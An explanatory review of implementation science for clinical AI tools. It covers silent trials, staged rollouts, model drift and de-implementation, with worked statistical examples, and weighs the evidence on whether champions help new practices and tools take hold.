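# Introducing and withdrawing AI tools in clinical care: what implementation science shows

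## What is implementation science, and why are AI tools a special case?

Implementation science is the study of how people in health services adopt, use, sustain and stop practices and tools in routine care. Most of this work begins after a clinical trial has shown that a treatment, test or piece of software can help patients. Researchers then study whether clinics take it up, whether staff use it properly and whether they still use it a few years later. In *Welcome to Implementation Science*, the editorial that launched the journal *Implementation Science*, Eccles and Mittman (2006) defined implementation research as the study of methods to promote "the systematic uptake of research findings" into routine practice.

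Implementation science exists because good evidence often goes unused. According to a much-cited estimate, repeated in *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026), evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach routine practice. Hospitals can also formally adopt a technology but rarely use it. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites an audit in Norway, where 75% of hospitals had adopted telehealth in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties used it in 2013.

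Clinical AI also began with a gap between research and practice. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers developed hundreds of algorithms for patient care during the COVID-19 pandemic, but only a fraction reached frontline services. More recently, some tools have spread faster than hospitals can supervise them. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) discusses a survey in which two-thirds of hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) reported using AI in their clinical work. They mostly used large language models, and mostly without any integration into their hospital's systems.

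### Whether a tool works, and whether people use it

Curran (2020), in *Implementation science made too simple*, explains the field by calling any innovation "the thing". Effectiveness research investigates whether patients who receive the thing do better. Implementation research investigates how best to help people and places do the thing. Training, reminders and feedback to staff are implementation strategies, and researchers judge these strategies by how much and how well staff do the thing.

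A model may rank patients by risk accurately and still change nothing, because the alert appears on a screen that no nurse opens. How well an AI tool works also depends partly on how people use it. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Maw and colleagues describe, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model on its own outperformed the doctors. In a later trial, Everett and colleagues gave doctors targeted training and fixed whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view, and diagnostic accuracy rose markedly.

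Implementation researchers normally expect to know whether an intervention works before turning to how to implement it. *Implementation science*, a 2024 primer, states this expectation explicitly. Clinical AI tools often don't meet it. Hogg, Gunatilleke and Maniatopoulos (2025) observe in *Place-based evidence for clinical artificial intelligence implementation* that the kinds of evidence decision makers traditionally value most remain scarce for these tools.

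Researchers measure use through implementation outcomes. In *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2025) extracted 55 different labels for these outcomes from 53 publications. The most influential list has eight outcomes, and Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023) restate its definitions in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*. Four of the eight describe things an observer can check.

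Adoption is the decision or first action to use an innovation. A hospital that has signed a contract for an alert system and switched it on has adopted it, whatever happens next. Fidelity is the degree to which staff deliver the innovation as its designers intended, for instance whether a nurse examines each flagged patient within the time the protocol sets. Reach, which Proctor and colleagues call penetration, is the number of people who receive the innovation divided by the number eligible for it. If the alert runs on three of ten equally busy wards, its reach is 30%. Sustainability is the extent to which the organisation keeps the innovation going.

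Of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, 39.3% examined fidelity and 26.5% adoption, but only 16.0% examined penetration and 15.8% sustainability. Long-term use is therefore among the less studied parts of the subject, which is a problem for software whose performance can change from year to year. All four outcomes measure use, so a harmful tool would score well on each of them if every ward adopted it, used it exactly as intended and kept it for a decade.

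### Two frameworks

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is a catalogue of factors that help or hinder an implementation. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version, which has 48 main factors in five domains: the innovation, the outer setting (laws, funding, outside pressure), the inner setting (the hospital's culture, staffing and computer systems), the individuals involved, and the process of implementation. One of the factors is trialability, the degree to which a site can test an innovation on a small scale and undo it. Of the experienced users who rated the older version, 58% found it at least partly more complicated than necessary.

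NASSS stands for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Greenhalgh and colleagues built the framework from a literature review and six British case studies, among them video consultations and a data warehouse with predictive risk modelling. It has seven domains: the condition, the technology, its value, the people who adopt it, the organisation, the wider system, and how all of these adapt to one another over time. Users classify the challenges in each domain as simple, complicated or complex. In the case studies, complicated programmes were hard but possible to implement, while programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became part of mainstream care. Greenhalgh and colleagues offer the framework as a guide to discussion and warn against treating it as a checklist. It is particularly useful for AI because it covers why technologies are abandoned,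 while most earlier frameworks dealt with introducing them.

### Champions, and the work of stopping

A champion is a staff member who volunteers or is appointed by managers to promote an innovation and help colleagues adopt it. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) includes enthusiasm in its definition. The evidence on whether champions make a difference is mixed.

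Three other roles overlap with the champion's. Shea (2021), in *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects*, distinguishes a champion, who pushes one particular change, from an opinion leader, who influences what colleagues think about many subjects. A facilitator has expertise in the subject and coaches or supports the people doing the implementing. A super user is a staff member who trains on a tool first and then trains colleagues. Yuan, Bradley and Nembhard (2015), in *A mixed methods study of how clinician 'super users' influence others*, studied nurses who did this during the introduction of an electronic health record. On a ward installing an alert, the champion might be a junior doctor who argues for it at every handover, the opinion leader a senior nurse whose views carry weight on any subject, and the facilitator a visiting improvement specialist. The super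 user might be a nurse who learns to use the alert first and then shows colleagues how to acknowledge it.

One person can hold several of these roles, and researchers do not reliably distinguish them. Pettersen, Eide and Berg (2024), in *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services*, counted facilitators, opinion leaders and super users as champions. Damschroder and colleagues merged the champion role with that of the formally appointed leader because CFIR users could not tell the two apart. A published finding about "champions" may therefore be based partly on people who did a rather different job.

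De-implementation means deliberately removing, replacing, reducing or restricting a practice already in use. *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions* (Norton and Chambers, 2020) distinguishes these four actions. Withdrawal means de-implementing an AI tool, whether the hospital pauses, restricts, replaces or retires it. It has to be deliberate because a tool that staff have stopped looking at may still be running, and may still be on the hospital's list of safety measures. Researchers have given less thought to stopping practices than to starting them. Curran acknowledges that his one-slide summary of implementation science leaves out de-implementation.

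### Three kinds of tool

A prediction model uses data from the patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of a future event, for example a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care. In many hospitals the clinician sees only an alert, which fires when the estimate crosses a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but produces more false alarms.

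Image-reading tools analyse X-rays, scans or pathology slides. They may mark a suspected fracture, outline a tumour or move an urgent scan up the radiologist's queue. Their output concerns what is already in the image, so a second reader can in principle check it the same day.

AI scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. A scribe can leave out a symptom, attach a drug to the wrong date or add an examination that never took place. Some of these mistakes can do much more harm than others, so no single accuracy figure describes a scribe well. Maw and colleagues describe the early studies as promising, with benefits that vary across care settings and workflows.

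All three differ from older rule-based software, in which human experts write the logic ("if potassium is above this level, warn the doctor"). Developers of AI tools instead use machine learning to derive the logic from data. Peek and colleagues note that such systems can capture subtle patterns in real practice but can also reproduce its errors and biases.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the basic measures. It admits 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate. A prediction model flags 135 patients, 40 of them correctly.

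| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten flags are therefore wrong, despite the tool's respectable sensitivity and specificity, because patients who stay well greatly outnumber those who deteriorate.

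Calibration, which the table cannot show, is how closely predicted risks match actual event rates. If the model gives 100 patients each a 20% risk and about 20 of them deteriorate, it is well calibrated at that level.

### What sets AI apart from a drug or a guideline

A tablet of a given drug has the same contents in every hospital. A guideline has a text that anyone can read, and its publisher dates each revision. An AI tool is less fixed than either in four ways.

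The model's accuracy depends on local data. Suppose a second hospital installs the same model, and only 20 of its 1,000 patients deteriorate. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags 16 patients correctly and 98 wrongly, and its positive predictive value falls from about 30% to 14%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, because hospitals differ in which tests they order, when they order them and how they record the results. Hogg and colleagues accept that evidence about an AI tool has limited value outside the setting where it was gathered, and argue that researchers should share methods that each site can use to gather its own. A drug's effect can also vary between populations, but it does not normally depend on how a hospital codes its blood tests.

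An AI tool's performance can also change over time after the hospital has approved it. This is called drift, and it results from changes in patients, care, data or software. A new laboratory analyser or admissions policy can be enough to cause it. A vendor may also update the model, and the clinicians who read its output may never hear of it. *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* (2024) identifies a gap in research on how hospitals and suppliers manage their contracts, including maintenance after deployment.

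Errors are hard to see one patient at a time. In the invented hospital, 95 of 135 alarms are false on an ordinary day, so a nurse learns almost nothing from another false alarm about whether the model has got worse. Missed cases are rarer than false alarms. A ward that receives 100 of the 1,000 admissions will have about five patients who deteriorate. The model misses one of them at 80% sensitivity and would miss two at 60%, but nobody on the ward could tell the extra case from bad luck. The problem is different with scribes, because only someone who remembers what the patient said can notice an omission from the note.

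Clinicians' responses to alerts also alter the records that analysts later use to judge the model. Suppose that staff treat the 40 patients whom the model flagged correctly, and that prompt treatment saves 20 of them from deteriorating. The records now show 30 deteriorations, of which the model flagged 20. Apparent sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 67%, and positive predictive value from about 30% to 15%, only because the alerts helped. If a developer retrains the model on those records, it may start to score such patients as low-risk. Alerts can also make the model look better than it is, when they prompt extra tests that find mild cases nobody would otherwise have recorded.

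Some of this applies to older software. A hand-written risk score can also lose accuracy when the patient population changes, and staff respond to its warnings. AI tools differ largely in degree, and in how easily a clinician can inspect their logic and spot what has gone wrong.

### How far older evidence carries over

Much of the evidence in implementation science comes from other innovations, and for some purposes it is a reasonable guide to AI tools. Peek and colleagues cite a review by Hogg and colleagues of 111 qualitative studies, which found that most factors affecting the uptake of rule-based decision support also applied to AI. The exceptions were intellectual property, regulation and sociocultural attitudes. But 70% of the review's findings came from healthcare professionals, and the findings concern what makes a system easier or harder to introduce. They are weaker evidence about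 how staff monitor a model once it is running.

There is less direct evidence on AI. Peek and colleagues examined 31 papers from 2022 and 2023. Of these, 22 reported the views of clinicians and other stakeholders, and three tested whether an implementation was feasible. Published accounts of failures are especially scarce. The systematic review *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* (2024) included only successful cases, partly because so few hospitals had published unsuccessful ones. Any account of how hospitals notice and remove a bad model therefore has to rely, for now, on a good deal of indirect evidence.

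## What does a careful introduction of a clinical AI tool involve?

To introduce an AI tool carefully, a hospital defines the clinical problem, tests the tool on the hospital's own past data, runs it silently, releases it to a few users, expands in stages, and monitors it for as long as it stays in use. Each step can expose failures that the earlier ones could not. Writers on clinical AI often fail to distinguish these steps. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, warns that they cite studies of very different designs as if all of them supported the same claims about deployment.

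### Defining the problem

In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask developers to state five things before anyone chooses a model: the problem, the tool's place in the care pathway, its intended users, the action that should follow from its output, and the plans for its upkeep. Many teams neglect the action. In *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that studies often predict whichever outcome is easiest to extract from hospital records, even if clinicians can do nothing with the prediction. Si and colleagues point out that even an accurate model of who will develop psychosis may do little for prevention, because few effective preventive treatments exist.

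Defining the problem can rule out a tool whose output nobody could act on, or one that doesn't fit into the working day. GPs found that CanRisk, which estimates the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, took longer to complete than a typical appointment. Si and colleagues think working with users earlier might have prevented this. Defining the problem does not show whether a model's predictions are right.

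### Testing on local past data

Next, the hospital runs the model on past patients' records, for which the outcomes are already known. Analysts often summarise the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

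The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when researchers tested it independently at a large academic centre. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, its AUROC there was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. A hospital could have learned this by testing the model on its own records before showing alerts to nurses. The second version is much better, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the site, so a good result at one hospital only roughly predicts the result at another.

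Testing a tool on past data can mislead in two ways. A finished record contains laboratory results that may have arrived hours after the model would have needed them, so the tool can look more accurate than it would be in use. Past patients' care also already included warnings from existing systems. If staff prevented a collapse after one of those warnings, the test counts the new model's prediction of that collapse as a false alarm, as also happens when staff act on a model's own alerts. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that ignoring existing warning systems can produce paradoxical results.

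### Silent running

In silent running, the tool processes live patient data, but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital later compares the tool's predictions with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset. The team then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, and its AUROC fell to 0.50. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

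The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, but many of the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where it reached an AUROC of 0.91, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. No test on the original dataset could have revealed the fault, because every image in it had the same format.

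A silent run can also find faults even with very few patients. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes the preparations for PRECISE, a trial of an algorithm that sorts patients into four groups and triggers an alert when a doctor orders saline for patients in one of them. The team checked 25 cases by hand. In four of them a vital sign was missing, but the record system had entered a zero in its place and the algorithm had classified the patient anyway. The team fixed this, checked 25 more cases and found no errors. A random sample of 25 will miss a fault that affects 16% of patients only about 1% of the time, but it will miss a fault that affects 1% of patients 78% of the time.

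Language models can go through the same stage. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads clinical notes and extracts side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 past notes, the system had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number with a maximum of 1. In three months of silent running in 2025, on 884 new notes, the system scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the later ones also cover severity, the suspected cause and how certain the clinician was. Gallifant and colleagues had expected some decline, and attribute it to changes in how clinicians write notes and in the mix of patients.

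During a silent run, unlike in any later step, the tool cannot alter the outcomes used to judge it. Older warning systems still can, so the early warning paradox remains. Having few deteriorations to count can also make the results imprecise. If the hypothetical hospital with 50 deteriorations per 1,000 admissions ran its model silently on 1,000 admissions and measured a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 89%. Because clinicians do not see the output, a silent run also cannot show whether they will read it, trust it too much or grow tired of it.

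### How many tools get this far

Few published tools go through a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent evaluations. *STEP* (2026), a paper on silent trials in pathology, reports that they came from 16 countries. By comparison, Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 250,000 publications had described new clinical prediction models by 2024. Hospitals can run a tool silently without publishing anything, so the true number of silent trials is certainly higher than 75. Most of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians established about the patients.

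Examples of the later stages are also scarce. Deng and colleagues cite reviews that found 86 randomised trials of clinical machine learning and 56 prognostic models in use. Regulatory clearance does not mean that a device has been tested in a prospective trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials, and found that three had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission.

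No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. In *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues describe the lack of local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major gap. McCradden says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that her group would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools.

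### Release to a few users

Once the tool has passed its silent run, a small group of clinicians starts to see its output, so that the hospital can learn whether they understand it, how long they take to use it and what they do next. Gallifant and colleagues tested this stage in a randomised crossover study in which 17 research staff extracted side effects from notes with and without the system. With the system, median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. The odds of getting every part of an answer right rose by 45%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 108%.

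A small release can catch a confusing screen, an alert that reaches the wrong person or a tool that wastes time, but it is too small to reveal rare harms. The first users are also often volunteers who like the tool, so their reactions may not predict how staff on the next ward will react.

### Expanding in stages

When more wards or hospitals join, the evaluators can start to ask whether patients do better because of the tool. Many hospitals simply compare the months before launch with the months after, but *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cautions that this comparison cannot separate an algorithm's effect from changes in staffing, patients and treatment over the same period.

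*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* followed 445 patients with small heart monitors under the skin, which send alerts to a clinic. After the clinics switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell from 4,261 to 2,509, a drop of 41.1%. But the filter suppressed only 1,007 of the 1,752 alerts that made up the drop. The other 745 never arose, so something else probably contributed to the fall.

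Comparing patients whose clinicians responded to an alert with those whose clinicians didn't can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses a study of a sepsis warning system in which mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. But clinicians may well respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or a shift is well staffed, and both affect survival regardless of the software.

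A stepped-wedge rollout deals with background change by randomising the order in which sites start using the tool. All sites begin without it, and at each step another site switches it on. The table shows cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions in four invented hospitals, with an asterisk where the tool is on. Arrests fall by one per quarter in all four hospitals for unrelated reasons, and the tool prevents one more.

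| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8* | 7* | 6* | 5* |
| B | 10 | 9 | 7* | 6* | 5* |
| C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6* | 5* |
| D | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5* |

Comparing the periods before and after the tool's introduction shows an average fall of 3.5 arrests at each of the four hospitals, but most of that fall is unrelated to the tool. Comparing hospitals within the same quarter gives the right answer. In quarter 3, for example, A and B have 7 arrests and C and D have 8, a difference of one. In practice, statisticians fit a single model to all the data. It treats each rate as the sum of the hospital's usual level, a change shared by all hospitals in that quarter, and the effect of the tool where it is on.

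The method relies on background changes being similar across sites. If hospital A hired a specialist sepsis team in the same month as its launch, the estimate would be wrong, and randomising only four hospitals offers little protection against such coincidences. A vendor's update halfway through would also make the result harder to interpret. Every site has the tool by the end, so if its harms take a year to appear, there are no sites without it left for comparison. Randomising some sites to go without the tool throughout avoids this last problem, but managers may find that harder to accept.

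A hybrid effectiveness-implementation study measures both the tool's effect on patients and its use. Researchers distinguish three types. Type 1 mainly tests the effect on patients and collects some information on use, type 2 gives both equal weight, and type 3 mainly tests a way of getting staff to use the tool while also tracking patient outcomes. Type 1 or 2 makes more sense for most AI tools because their benefit is still uncertain.

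A hybrid study can account for background change only if it has a suitable comparison group, which a stepped-wedge rollout can provide. The hybrid design itself helps explain the result. If arrests don't fall, the evaluators need to know whether nurses ignored the alerts or acted on them to no effect, since better training might solve the first problem but not the second. Such data are scarce. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, found verified measures of workflow in only 4.7% of the records it covered.

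### Routine monitoring

After rollout, monitoring can catch drift, faulty software updates and failures in particular groups of patients. Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, call for retesting when a hospital installs a tool and periodically afterwards. Monitoring is a poor way to find out whether the tool helped, because by then no comparison group remains and the alerts have changed the records.

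### A scheme modelled on drug trials

You et al. (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, arranged much of this sequence into four phases that mirror those of drug trials (summarised in Anbil and Khot, 2026, *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*). In phase 1 (safety), the team tests the tool on past data or in silent mode and checks for bias. In phase 2 (efficacy), the tool runs on live data with limited visibility to clinicians, while the team decides who will act on its output and sets thresholds for monitoring. In phase 3 (effectiveness), the team extends the tool to more settings and compares it with standard care. Stanford and Mass General Brigham, for example, piloted an AI scribe in several specialties and compared its notes with clinicians' own. In phase 4, the team monitors the tool and may update or withdraw it.

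The analogy with drug trials is only approximate in phase 1. Volunteers in a phase 1 drug trial take the drug, so it can harm them. An AI tool running silently doesn't affect anyone's care, and harm from trusting a wrong output can only appear once someone sees that output. Passing phase 1 therefore shows that a tool's predictions are reasonable, but not yet that it is safe to use.

SALIENT, an earlier framework, covers the whole path from developing a model to monitoring it. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* presents it as checklists of tasks for each stage and each component of the system. SALIENT is more detailed than the four phases and probably more useful to a hospital that builds its own model. The four phases suit a hospital that buys a finished product and needs to decide whether to take the next step. The developers of SALIENT mapped it to published studies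 of sepsis models but acknowledge it needs further validation.

### Why the stopping conditions come first

Si and colleagues mark each move from one stage to the next as a possible stop-or-go decision. The quality of that decision depends on the standard used to make it, and the best time to set the standard is before launch, when nobody has yet trained 200 nurses, announced the project to the board or built a reputation on it. Six months later, the people involved will find it easy to explain a bad result as a temporary early problem, and some of their explanations will be plausible.

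The kidney model illustrates the difficulty. Its AUROC of 0.50 seemed reason enough to abandon it, but the cause was a file format, and the team was right to persist. They could investigate safely because the tool was silent and no child's care depended on it. They had also aimed for 90% sensitivity, because the clinicians considered missed obstructions particularly harmful, and they tested the repaired model on new patients. If the tool had been live, patients would have been exposed to its errors during each round of diagnosis and repair. A written condition for pausing a live tool lets a team investigate without that risk.

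Self-interest can affect testing even earlier. Deng and colleagues suspect that the prospect of finding problems discourages some researchers from running prospective studies at all. The case for setting conditions in advance rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experimental evidence, but the conditions take little effort to write. A hospital that sets them too early may pick unrealistic numbers, so a sensible time is after the silent run, when it knows roughly how the tool performs locally, and before any clinician sees an alert. In a stepped-wedge rollout, the team can check the conditions before each new site starts. Deng and colleagues also want protocols set in advance for recalibrating or updating a model that deteriorates.

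### Can a small hospital afford this?

Staged testing takes time, money and technical staff. Deng and colleagues note that silent running requires a hospital to connect the model to its clinical systems, obtain approvals and keep everything working during the evaluation. Anbil and Khot expect such trials to take place mostly at large academic centres.

However, hospitals face much of the delay whether or not they test in stages. Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, followed five NHS hospitals installing software to find spinal fractures on CT scans. Data-protection approval took 5 to 13 months. Four of the hospitals then needed another 7 to 13 months before the software analysed its first scan, and the fifth withdrew. The silent runs of the kidney model and the immunotherapy system lasted only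 five and three months respectively, not counting preparation.

One answer to the objection is for hospitals to share the work. Anbil and Khot want large centres to pass on their lessons to community hospitals. In the NHS project, an experienced hospital in Oxford gave the others its completed forms and a map of the process. This helped only partly, because the other hospitals' own departments asked for further documents that Oxford had no template for. A tool's performance also varies between sites, so a small hospital cannot rely on another's results alone. It could use the other hospital's protocol and large-sample evidence, then check its own data feed on a few dozen patients, as the PRECISE team did.

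The other reply is to test low-risk tools more lightly. Regulators already do this, and Si and colleagues explain that a tool's intended use determines its risk class and how much evidence is expected. A program that suggests appointment times could reasonably skip most of the steps above, but a sepsis alert could not. AI scribes are harder to classify because they look like office software but can leave a symptom out of the record. Anbil and Khot note that hospitals in the United States do not need certification from the Food and Drug Administration to use models they have built themselves. The hospital may therefore be the only one to assess the risk of those tools.

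## Do champions make a new practice or tool take hold?

Many hospitals appoint champions in the hope that staff will start using a new tool sooner and keep using it. Organisations with champions tend to adopt more innovations, but researchers have rarely tested whether the champions are the cause. Evidence that champions change clinicians' habits or improve patients' health is mixed. Nearly all of this research covers innovations other than AI, such as vaccination programmes, smoking advice and electronic health records. Some hospitals that have introduced AI scribes credit champions with part of their success, but they have not compared departments that had champions with departments that did not.

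### What 35 studies found

Santos and colleagues set out to separate the effect of champions from that of other implementation strategies. They screened 7,566 records and included 35 quantitative studies, most of them from North America. In 25 of the studies, researchers measured only whether survey respondents thought a champion was present, usually with a single yes-or-no question. Four studies described the appointment of champions, and the other six used questionnaires about what the champion was like or did.

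The studies differed too much for Santos and colleagues to calculate an average effect, so they used vote counting. They classed a study as positive if at least 60% of its relevant results significantly favoured champions, and judged champions effective for an outcome if at least 60% of the studies were positive. The table shows the four outcomes with enough studies for a conclusion.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
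|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by the organisation | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use by clinicians | 17 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Clinicians' knowledge and attitudes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient outcomes | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Use by the organisation was the only outcome to pass the 60% mark. With one fewer positive study, its share would have been 57%, and Santos and colleagues would have called that result mixed too.

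Vote counting also ignores the size and precision of each effect. Ellerbeck and colleagues studied the use of aspirin and beta-blockers after heart attacks in 44 American hospitals. All four results favoured hospitals with a physician champion, and the odds ratios ranged from 1.17 to 4.14. An odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more likely where there was a champion. Only one result was statistically significant, so the study counts as showing no effect, although a larger study might have found an effect.

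Champions may find it easier to influence an organisation's decisions than the habits of its staff. A persuasive doctor may need to convince only a few managers to buy a system, but hundreds of colleagues then decide every day whether to use it. Colleagues in other professions may be especially hard to persuade. In one intensive care unit, Campbell and colleagues appointed six nurses to champion sepsis screening for four weeks. Nurses followed the screening protocol significantly more often afterwards, but doctors were no more likely to start the treatment protocol for patients with severe sepsis. A hospital introducing a sepsis alert could easily have the same problem if all its champions are nurses.

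Three of the 35 studies measured both use and patient outcomes. In all three, champions were associated with greater use but not with a significant improvement for patients. One of them, by Whitebird and colleagues, followed a depression programme in 42 clinics. Clinics with a strong champion enrolled more patients (a correlation of 0.60). The correlation between having a strong champion and remission was 0.40, but its confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.77, so the study could not rule out either a substantial benefit or no benefit.

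### Two studies of smoking advice

One of the strongest positive results comes from 19 primary care clinics in Oregon. Bentz, Bayley and colleagues (2007), in *Provider feedback to improve 5A's tobacco cessation in primary care*, tested whether monthly feedback reports would lead clinicians to do more for patients who smoked. All the clinics could refer smokers by fax to a telephone counselling service. The odds of referral were 3.44 times as high in clinics with a champion (confidence interval 2.35 to 5.03). At that odds ratio, if clinics without a champion referred 2% of their smokers, clinics with one would refer about 6.6%.

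Santos and colleagues list this study as their only cluster randomised trial (one that randomises whole clinics instead of individual patients). But Bentz and colleagues randomised the feedback reports, not the champions, whom they identified by interviewing clinic managers and lead nurses. They defined a champion as someone who believed that helping people to stop smoking was important and who publicly advocated the fax referrals. A clinic whose staff had no interest in the programme was unlikely to have such a person, so having a champion may partly reflect how keen the clinic already was.

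The champions also complicated the test of the feedback. By chance, 67.5% of smokers in the control clinics attended a clinic with a champion, compared with 37.4% in the feedback clinics. The two groups referred almost the same share of smokers, 3.6% and 3.9%. Bentz and colleagues found that feedback raised the odds of referral by 53%, but only after adjusting for champions and for how ill the patients were. Anyone comparing wards with and without an AI tool could have the same problem, and should at least record which wards have a champion.

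The one clearly negative result also concerns smoking. Strasser and colleagues surveyed directors and coordinators at 203 American cystic fibrosis centres about a guideline for helping patients' parents to stop smoking. The more strongly respondents reported having a designated champion, the less likely their centre was to have put the guideline into practice (odds ratio 0.47). Champions may have put colleagues off, or centres may have appointed them because they were struggling with the guideline.

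### Why a survey cannot show that champions caused uptake

Most of the 35 studies were cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured champions and uptake at a single point in time. The two can then be associated even if champions have no effect. Suppose 100 clinics are deciding whether to use a new tool. Half are well staffed, and 80% of these take it up, with or without a champion. The other half are short of staff, and 30% of these take it up, with or without a champion. The well-staffed clinics are more likely to have someone with time to be a champion, so uptake will be higher among clinics with a champion than among those without one.

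| | Clinics with a champion | Of these, using the tool | Clinics without a champion | Of these, using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Short of staff | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All clinics | 50 | 35 | 50 | 20 |

Overall, 70% of the clinics with a champion use the tool, compared with 40% of the others. The odds ratio is 3.5, about the same as in the Oregon clinics, even though the champions contributed nothing. Statisticians can correct for differences in staffing, managers' encouragement or morale only if somebody has measured them.

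Successful uptake can also create champions. At McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, doctors who found that an AI scribe saved them time gradually became informal champions (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*). A survey at that point would have found champions wherever the scribe was popular.

The same person often reports both whether there was a champion and whether the practice took hold. Alidina and colleagues asked 368 operating-room staff about checklists for emergencies. Staff who said a champion had helped were no more likely to report regular use of the checklists, but those who named the lack of a champion as a barrier had less than half the odds of reporting regular use. People whose project has failed may be more inclined to say that it lacked a champion.

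A few studies had stronger designs. Slaunwhite and colleagues randomly allocated champions to 23 units of a Canadian hospital and compared those units with 23 matched ones. Staff vaccination against influenza was 11% higher in the units with champions, where it rose from 44% to 54% in a year. Santos and colleagues classify this as a case-control study, but it comes closer to a randomised test of champions than the Oregon trial does. The result may not apply well to AI tools, because a vaccination takes a few minutes once a year, whereas a nurse may have to respond to a model's alerts on every shift.

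Soni and colleagues studied what happened in an Indian neonatal unit when its two champions left. The champions had trained nurses in skin-to-skin care, in which a mother holds her baby against her chest, and had shown mothers educational videos. After they left, the odds that a mother used skin-to-skin care fell by about half, and its average duration fell by almost an hour and a half a day. Breastfeeding, which the champions had also promoted, did not change significantly. Other things may have changed in the unit over those years, but the timing suggests that the champions had made a difference and that the practice still depended on them. If a hospital relies on one enthusiastic doctor to promote an AI tool, use will probably fall when that doctor leaves.

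Trials of programmes that combined champions with other measures add only a little evidence. Santos and colleagues cite a 2021 review of such programmes in long-term care homes, in which Hall and colleagues concluded from three randomised trials, with low certainty, that champions may help staff follow guidelines.

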